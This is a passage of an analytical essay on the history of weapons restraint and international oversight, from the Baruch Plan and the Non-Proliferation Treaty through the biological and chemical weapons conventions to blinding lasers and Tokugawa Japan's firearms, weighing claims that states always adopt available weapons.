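The committee's consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone could work. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have had to keep guessing at the owners' intentions. The consultants wanted an international authority to run the dangerous plants itself. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* explains that the authority's control would have started at the mine. This would have made inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant in national hands would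 have been a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the original report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment that no Security Council member could veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) writes that under the plan, the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

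Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. Each country's plan put the risk on the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme and let foreigners into its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to give up those bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

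Historians disagree about who was more to blame. Joy reported that Richard Rhodes found fault with both sides. Those who blame Washington can point out that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. The United States also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

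The evidence against Moscow is stronger. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before anyone had drafted either plan. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to his delegation complained that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, and the following month Stalin let his foreign minister, Molotov, propose inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The paper argues that Stalin wanted a reasonable-looking alternative that would deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

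If so, Baruch's veto clause mattered less than his critics believe. Punishing either superpower would have risked a war, whether or not it had a veto. A more tactful American offer would probably have failed too. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept it from going further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

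### How many states stopped

No international body owned the bomb, and American officials expected it to spread quickly. Vermeer recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa. All but South Africa still have them, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Don't Let American Allies Go Nuclear* estimates that perhaps 40 more are technically advanced enough to build them.

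States that considered the bomb and stopped are harder to count. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Another institute's summary of the paper gives 16 launched programmes instead of 17.

The political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, whose 2004 dataset many later studies use, also divided the process into exploring, pursuing and acquiring. In their scheme, a state explores the bomb when its leaders authorize a study of the option or tie nuclear research to a defence agency. It pursues the bomb when it takes a further step, such as a cabinet-level decision or the development of equipment that has no other use. Cabinets rarely publish such decisions, and most nuclear equipment has other uses, so careful researchers can classify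 the same country differently. Verfassungsblog gives a range of about 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Doubtful cases probably account for much of the gap between those figures.

The proportion of states that "gave up" nuclear weapons also depends heavily on which group of states one starts with. The table uses Bleek's figures for every group except the first.

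| Starting group | States | Have no weapons today | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically able to build them | about 49 | about 40 | 82% |
| Explored a programme | 31 | 22 | 71% |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| Acquired weapons | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The further a state's nuclear weapons programme advanced, the less likely the state was to give it up. This must be partly because the states that went furthest wanted the bomb most. But programmes also create laboratories and careers that depend on them, so it is probably easier to stop a state early. Not every state in the third row chose to stop. For example, the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme.

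### Five cases

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, sort states by the threat they face, their strength relative to their enemies and the protection they have from allies. In their theory, a weak state with no protector risks an attack before it can finish a bomb, while a state with a reliable protector has little need for one. States are most likely to get the bomb when they face a serious threat and have enough strength, or enough protection, to survive the attempt.

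This helps distinguish free choice from pressure and from dependence on an ally. The table applies the five questions about forgoing a technology to five cases.

| Case | Within reach? | Real advantage? | Ready substitute? | Own choice? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes, within several years | Its generals thought so | Partly: a strong air force and hopes of American help | Mostly | Since 1968 |
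| South Korea | Probably, with imported equipment | Yes | American protection | No | Since the late 1970s |
| Argentina and Brazil | Close | Small | Little need for one | Yes, together | Since 1991 |
| South Africa | It had six bombs | Some, until about 1989 | None | Yes, though isolation hurt | Since 1991 |
| Ukraine | It had the warheads but not the codes | Yes | Written assurances, which failed | Only partly | Since 1996 |

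Sweden's decision to forgo nuclear weapons comes closest to a free choice. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the mid-1950s the commander of its armed forces openly wanted them for use against a Soviet invasion. Sweden had its own uranium and planned reactors that could also have produced plutonium. The governing Social Democrats were split. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards acquiring the bomb, while his foreign minister and the party's women's federation opposed it.

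To avoid a party quarrel, Erlander's government put off the decision and paid for "protection research" in the meantime. Officially this was research into defending the country against nuclear attack, but it included a good deal of work on weapon design. Over the next decade the armed forces realized that a bomb would take money from their aircraft, and the public turned against it. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and still has no nuclear weapons. Swedish leaders did privately expect American help in a war, though, and the United States encouraged them to buy its reactor fuel on condition that they used it peacefully.

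The United States pressed South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons programme. President Park Chung-hee began the programme in secret in the early 1970s, after the United States told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence and withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. His government arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. When American officials discovered the plan, they threatened to block finance for South Korea's civilian reactors and to reconsider the alliance. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in 1976, though some weapons research continued until Park's death in 1979. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan stop its own programme for the second time, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been informing the CIA fled to America.

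The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) lists West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia and Japan among the countries that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes between the 1950s and 1970s. The United States held them back mostly by promising to defend them. According to Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025), the United States also placed its own nuclear weapons on allied territory and trained allied pilots to deliver them. These countries went without their own nuclear weapons but continued to rely on American ones. This is good evidence that a protector can enforce restraint, but only on states that value its protection.

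Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule in the 1970s, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each secretly developed the ability to enrich uranium, which can produce bomb material. The two governments began to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980 and went much further after civilians returned to power in both countries. In 1987 and 1988 the two presidents visited each other's formerly secret plants. In 1990 Brazil's president publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had apparently dug for a nuclear test. In 1991 the countries created a joint agency in which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

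Argentina and Brazil had not fought a war since the 1850s, and it is doubtful that Argentina ever decided to build a bomb, so neither gave up much. But the case is strong evidence against the claim that oversight is naive, because two states that distrusted each other opened their most sensitive nuclear sites to each other's inspectors years before either joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

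South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. Its leaders feared the Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, including tens of thousands of Cuban troops in Angola. The leaders apparently planned to reveal the bombs in a crisis to force Western governments to help. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops. F. W. de Klerk, who became president the next year, ordered the bombs' destruction, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk told the public only in 1993. International inspectors then checked the programme's records and sites and found no sign that anything was missing.

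Vermeer reasonably calls this dismantling voluntary, but by then the bombs had lost most of their purpose and were an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. Many people also suspect that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. The case is better evidence that a state can prove it has disarmed than that states will disarm when threatened.

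Ukraine inherited around 1,900 long-range warheads, and many smaller ones, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had a missile industry and capable scientists, so it might eventually have gained control of some of them, but it had no factory for maintaining warheads and its economy was collapsing. The United States and Russia both pressed it to give them up. In return it received reactor fuel, money and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders but did not promise to fight for it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

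Nobody can know whether a Ukrainian nuclear arsenal would have prevented the war, or whether Russia would have attacked earlier to stop Ukraine from taking control of it. But any government now considering trading its weapons for security assurances knows that Ukraine made that trade and was later invaded.

Some states that have given up the bomb keep the ability to make one. Japan pledged in 1967 not to produce or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country, but it has advanced reactors, a large stock of separated plutonium and its own rockets. Argentina and Brazil can still enrich uranium. Such states can reverse their decision much faster than a state starting from nothing, so oversight has to detect cheating earlier.

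### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they may receive help with civilian nuclear technology. For many of them, the main benefit was probably that their neighbours made the same promise.

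Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. A member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. According to SpaceWar, only North Korea has left. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carries out the inspections under a separate agreement with each country. The country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors compare the declaration with the site's records, weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals so that nobody can move it unnoticed between visits. They try to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched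 uranium. They aim to detect such a loss within about a month if the material is almost ready for use in a weapon.

IAEA inspections work well for declared material and badly for secret sites. Before 1991, Iraq worked on a bomb in undeclared buildings at a nuclear complex that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. In response, the agency's members drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

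If a country does not comply, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that after the board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed several rounds of sanctions. In September 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, because Iran had refused inspectors access to sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. Enforcement of the treaty is still subject to the Security Council veto, the weakness that Baruch tried to remove. Russia and China both voted against the report and can veto new penalties, so these are unlikely.

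### Two rivals with a shared interest

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. After China's first test in 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric to study the problem. The committee reported that preventing further spread was "clearly in the national interest". Each new nuclear state would be harder for the superpowers to influence and might drag them into a war. The Soviet Union especially feared a West German bomb.

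The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to limit their competition by keeping their own allies and clients out of it. In 1977, for example, Soviet satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from both helped persuade South Africa to abandon the test.

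After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main suppliers of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, formed a group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. The Atoms for Peace programme, which the United States began in 1953, had spread civilian nuclear technology widely. Vermeer thinks it probably sped up the spread of weapons, though it also produced some of the most important parts of the later control system.

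The superpowers' shared interest explains much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's enforcement, and also why it was selective. The United States tolerated Israel's bomb, and in the 1980s it was lenient towards Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Argentina and Brazil had their own reasons to stop, so superpower pressure does not explain everything.

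The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging but limited precedent for global oversight. The United States and the Soviet Union, though hostile, worked together for decades to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, without having to trust each other very much. But they did not have to give up their own weapons. Controlling a technology that each rival most fears in the other's hands is closer to the problem of 1946, when the two countries failed to agree on international control of atomic energy.

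### What the record says about the two claims

About forty states could build nuclear weapons and have not, so it is false that every state able to get them will. This is a problem for Barnett and colleagues, who chose nuclear weapons as their test because they thought nothing could replace them. For dozens of countries, an ally's nuclear weapons have been a good enough replacement. Explaining their restraint this way would save the inevitability claim, but the claim would lose its best test because nuclear weapons would have a substitute.

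Many of the forty are therefore weak evidence of restraint. A convincing case would be a state that could build the bomb, faced a serious threat, had no nuclear ally and still abstained for decades. Sweden meets most of these conditions, although it faced a less direct threat than South Korea did. Ukraine since 2014 is perhaps the hardest test. It has nuclear expertise and no ally bound to defend it, and it has not built a bomb even though a nuclear-armed state has invaded it. But it would need years to build one, Russia would probably attack the program, and the Western governments it depends on oppose the idea. This fits Monteiro and Debs's theory that weak states abstain because trying to build a bomb is too dangerous.

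The states that wanted the bomb most have generally got it and kept it. Pakistan continued its programme despite American sanctions, and North Korea continued through a famine. Libya gave up an unfinished programme in 2003, but eight years later a rebellion with NATO air support overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have often cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

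The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts against the claim that global oversight is naive. Rival states agreed to limit the spread of their most powerful weapon, and most members have complied for more than fifty years, with only a handful caught cheating. Compliance was easier because most members never badly wanted the bomb. The five recognized nuclear states have not kept their side of the agreement nearly as well. They promised more than half a century ago to negotiate towards disarmament, and all of them still have nuclear weapons.

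### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Iran is now the treaty's most urgent problem. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors. The two countries attacked again in late February 2026, starting a longer war. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal that June, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), but were still negotiating in November.

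Iran says it remains in the treaty, but The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium since the bombing in June 2025. Inspectors can visit only the Bushehr power plant. The attacks also killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader under whom Iran officially forbade nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate about leaving the treaty.

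The former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian says in Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026) that Iranians fear inspectors' findings will reach the United States and Israel, which could use them to choose targets. This reason for keeping inspectors out is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off. Iran may also be hiding something, and inspectors who are kept out cannot tell which explanation is true.

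Other governments can draw opposite conclusions from the bombing. It suggests that being close to a weapon without having one is dangerous, which could deter a state from starting a weapons program or convince it to finish one quickly. In *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026), Chatham House still thinks that a credible ally offers better protection than a new and vulnerable arsenal. But it says that the case for restraint has been undermined by recent events, including the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and President Trump's order to resume nuclear testing.

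Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for the third review conference in a row they failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, because the treaty's obligations do not depend on these documents, but the conferences are the members' main chance to settle their complaints.

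The greater change is among America's allies. Dalton (2026) writes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons are now under American protection, and that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea are among those with some public debate about doing so. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country must "reach for opportunities related to nuclear weapons" (Defense One, 2025). Al Majalla's *Growing insecurity has states eyeing their own nukes* reports that in December 2025 a senior official close to Japan's prime minister told journalists that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

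Some of the encouragement to build nuclear weapons comes from Washington. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes a renewed American debate about letting certain allies get the bomb, or even helping them. In 2016, Trump had already called Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons inevitable and possibly beneficial, although he also worried about the bomb spreading. The American public seems less keen. *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a survey in which 71 per cent opposed a South Korean bomb.

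In a Gallup Korea poll from August 2026, 65 per cent of South Koreans favoured having nuclear weapons and 30 per cent opposed it (Kim Da-un, iNews24, 2026). Majorities of both main parties' supporters were in favour, with 78 per cent among the conservative party's and 60 per cent among the governing Democratic Party's. Support might fall if people had to consider sanctions or the loss of the American alliance. But if the United States stopped objecting, or if South Koreans stopped believing that it would defend them, the pressure that stopped Park in the 1970s would no longer work.

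No ally has announced a weapons programme, and any that did would face years of technical work and high costs. But the first to try could lead others to reconsider. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports on an American survey which found that if either Japan or South Korea acquired the bomb, support for doing the same could rise quickly in the other.

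## Other weapons that states renounced or left unbuilt

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, while keeping its nuclear weapons. It asked for nothing in return. In 1971 and 1972 it destroyed its biological stockpile and converted the facilities to other work.

### Biological weapons

When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the government knew that they worked. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* reports that secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. It suggests that Nixon's announcement deliberately implied the opposite, so that poorer countries would not bother acquiring a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. Nixon was also facing criticism at home and abroad over the use of toxic herbicides in Vietnam. And the United States could threaten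 nuclear retaliation against anyone who attacked it with germs, so it lost little by giving up its own. These motives were self-interested, but the United States still gave up a working weapon.

Britain, which had already closed its own programme, then proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft banned research and included some on-site verification, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed on 10 April 1972 and in force since March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, but it doesn't give anyone the right to inspect.

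The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme in history.

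It is still unclear why the Soviet Union did this. One possible reason is that American intelligence agencies had been feeding it false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the American programme was continuing in secret. Officials in Washington stopped the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the lie did not affect the Soviet decision, though the surviving documents don't mention it. But the United States had in fact disarmed, and without inspections it had no good way to prove this to a rival that had been told otherwise.

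The outside world learned about the Soviet programme mostly by luck. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many foreign experts believed them. In 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Over the next two years American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with the Soviet government up to fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

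In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials who ran it, but he left them in their posts. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but it let the talks on arranging the visits drag on until they ended in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main military sites were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia could say whether the work had stopped.

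The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence in the history of arms control for the view that oversight is naive. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, was cheating before it signed and continued for about twenty years. The treaty had no inspections, so the case shows only that a rival may break a promise that nobody can check. But a Soviet government that was planning to cheat would probably have refused to sign a treaty with serious inspections. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has none.

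Some evidence suggests that access would have helped. In the 1990s, American and European aid programmes paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian use. This let foreigners into the buildings, and Leitenberg writes that this access assured them that the work there had become legitimate.

The American record counts against the inevitability claim. The United States has kept to its decision for 57 years, although its main rival was building the weapon for at least two decades of that time. It did not restart its own programme when it learned of the Soviet one. However, it had only suspicions until 1989, and by the time it was sure, the Soviet Union was falling apart. The decision was therefore never put to the hardest test, which would have been clear proof in the middle of the Cold War that the other side was far ahead.

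### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, provides for the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their stocks and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the destruction of the stocks, and visit ordinary chemical plants to make sure nobody is diverting materials. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, although no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

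Eight countries declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, and the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes in all. The United States and Russia had missed their deadlines by years, largely because burning or neutralizing old munitions safely was slow and expensive. The convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

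This is a much better result than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has produced. The two largest owners of chemical weapons were nuclear rivals, and each destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes in front of international inspectors. They gave up less military advantage than the tonnage suggests, because modern armies carry masks and protective suits, and both countries still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But they had kept these stocks for decades at great expense, so their generals evidently thought the weapons had some value.

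Syria is the convention's worst failure. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a nerve gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed roughly 1,400 people in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia brokered a deal, and Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention. It declared 26 locations and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in the middle of a civil war, an impressive achievement for the inspectors. But the government kept some weapons and continued to use them. In its fifth report, published in January 2026, the OPCW team that identifies the culprits in attacks found that a helicopter of Assad's air force had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in 2016, injuring 35 people.

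The inspectors did not trust Syria's declaration, and from 2014 on they kept a list of the questions it left open, which grew to 26. They could not resolve most of them while Assad was in power, and in 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN investigation that had been assigning blame for chemical attacks.

The inspectors made faster progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported in March that more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme and that 19 of the 26 questions were still open. In May the Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities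 for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW had last verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria in 2014.

Even a willing government can make verification difficult. The OPCW had asked Syria's new authorities to leave 75 suspicious gas cylinders untouched at a base near Aleppo. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day, they said that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier and that they had reportedly been destroyed there. This may have been just disorganization, but the inspectors can no longer check what was in the cylinders.

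Russia's conduct is a more serious problem for the treaty, because Russia is a great power with a veto. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it in combat, partly because soldiers under attack can't tell whether a cloud of gas is tear gas or something worse. Ukraine says Russian forces have used riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) gives Ukraine's count of 3,000 incidents in which soldiers needed medical attention. Western intelligence agencies think Russia is trying to drive soldiers from their trenches into the open, where its troops can shoot them.

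OPCW-approved laboratories have confirmed tear gas in samples from one trench that Ukraine says a Russian drone attacked in September 2024. The laboratories can't tell who dropped the grenade, but Ukrainian investigators blamed Russia after finding a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that showed it falling. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that in November 2026 officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an immediate end to the practice. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. In a separate accusation, five European governments concluded in February 2026 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with a toxin.

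The OPCW has limited powers to deal with any of this. Its members gave it a standing mandate to identify culprits in Syria, but it would need a new decision from them to do the same in Ukraine. Its head said in March that it has no authority to act on its own initiative in Sudan, where there are also allegations.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have destroyed nearly all declared chemical weapons, though some governments violate it on a small scale and mostly go unpunished. That is a good result for chemical weapons, because a few dozen hidden bombs can cause terrible suffering but can't end a civilization. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for a technology that could. Of the two treaties, only the biological one covers weapons that might someday be that dangerous, and nobody can verify compliance with it.

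### Radioactive dust

States have also dropped several weapons before using them widely, sometimes without a treaty. One example is radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American physicists considered them during the Second World War, partly because they feared Germany would think of the idea too. The US Army tested some in Utah after the war. General Douglas MacArthur later said he had wanted to lay a radioactive belt across the north of Korea to keep Chinese troops out.

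*Death Dust*, by Meyer, Bidgood and Potter, shows that both the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested radiological weapons before abandoning them. A later book of the same title, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, adds programmes in Britain, Egypt and Iraq. Practical problems discouraged these efforts. The radioactive material was hard to make in quantity, lost its strength in storage and endangered the people who handled it. By the mid-1950s both superpowers had plenty of nuclear weapons, which did more damage more reliably. In 1979 they jointly proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons, but the negotiations never produced one.

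This case shows that states don't build every weapon they can. But since the generals had something better, it is little evidence of whether they could resist a weapon they really wanted.

### Rain as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft flew more than 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Laos and its neighbours. The military hoped to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Nobody could establish how well this worked without knowing how much rain would have fallen anyway. Journalists began to expose the operation in 1971, and the flights stopped after *The New York Times* published a detailed account in July 1972. Senator Claiborne Pell then pressed for an international ban.

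The Soviet Union also supported the idea, and on 18 May 1977 states signed a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. The convention has no inspectors and covers only changes with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, so smaller efforts remain legal.

The weather-modification flights of the Vietnam era ended almost five years before anyone signed a treaty against them, so publicity and doubts about the results explain their end better than the treaties that Verfassungsblog credits. The 1977 convention may still have discouraged later attempts, though there is little sign that anyone was eager to make one. In 2012, however, Vladimir Putin included "geophysical" and "genetic" weapons in a list of arms that Russia should develop. Leitenberg notes that geophysical weapons would violate the 1977 convention and genetic weapons the Biological Weapons Convention.

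### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s the US Army was developing portable lasers that could damage an enemy's optical equipment and, inevitably, the eyes of anyone looking through it. A Chinese company was already advertising a laser weapon. Sweden, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for years for a ban on weapons that blind people. The Pentagon resisted for a long time because it worried that a ban would endanger its other lasers, such as rangefinders.

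The United States reversed its position in September 1995, and the next month states adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The US Army cancelled its main portable laser at about the same time. The protocol doesn't cover rangefinders or lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which made it much easier for armies to accept.

Unlike the weather weapons, these lasers worked, and they would have been cheap and silent. But a soldier with a rifle can already put an enemy out of action at the same distance. The United States also had good reason to worry about its pilots, who depend on their eyesight and would have been obvious targets once other countries had such lasers. Horror at the idea of young men coming home blind helped get the ban adopted, but by then militaries had no strong interest in keeping the lasers.

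### Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb

In 1954 Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote the hydrogen bomb, proposed one with a yield of 10,000 megatons. Verfassungsblog puts this at 670,000 times the yield of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. It would have been about 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested. Of the weapons that states left unbuilt, it sounds the most like an existential-scale technology.

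Teller's laboratory wanted to develop the weapon, but the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission were unenthusiastic. One of them, Isidor Rabi, reportedly dismissed the proposal as an advertising stunt. The armed forces never made the weapon a requirement, and it was never built.

The 10,000-megaton bomb would have been a poor weapon because the area an explosion flattens grows only with about the two-thirds power of its yield. By that rule, the bomb would flatten about 460 times as much land as a one-megaton bomb. Ten thousand one-megaton bombs have the same total yield but would flatten more than 20 times as much land as the single large one. A general could also aim the smaller bombs at separate targets and deliver them with ordinary aircraft.

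The United States refused to build Teller's enormous bomb, but the military acquired as much destructive power in smaller weapons, which were more effective. By 1960 the American stockpile had a total yield of about 20,000 megatons, twice that of Teller's bomb.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

People have long cited Tokugawa Japan as evidence that a society can abandon a powerful weapon. Their source is usually *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in great numbers. At the battle of Nagashino in 1575, Oda Nobunaga's gunners helped destroy a famous cavalry army. Perrin thought that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any European country.

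Then, in Perrin's account, Japan gradually turned back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought the gunsmiths under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin gave several reasons. The samurai were numerous and resented a weapon that let a peasant kill them from a distance, the sword had great symbolic and aesthetic value, and the country was hard enough to invade that it could rely on old-fashioned weapons. He wrote that the lesson for the nuclear age was that people can control their technology selectively if they want to.

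Historians of Japan have raised serious objections to Perrin's account. There was no general ban on firearms. The shogunate used guns to crush a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, lords stocked them in their castles, and gunnery schools kept teaching. The historian David Howell describes how common guns were in farming villages, where people used them to scare off or kill the animals that ate their crops. Verfassungsblog lists a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" among its examples of restraint, which overstates even Perrin's claim.

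The shogunate controlled gun production, and gun technology stopped advancing. The simplest explanation is that Japan was at peace and had little need for better guns. After 1638 it had no major war for more than two centuries, and the shogunate kept the lords under firm control and most foreigners out. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese began to modernize their weapons at once.

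The case therefore supports the argument that competition drives states to adopt weapons, since restraint lasted as long as there was no competitor. It could also be an argument for a strong central authority, which advocates of international ownership wanted in 1946, but it isn't an example of rivals agreeing to disarm.

### What the lasting cases have in common

The table applies the same five questions as before.

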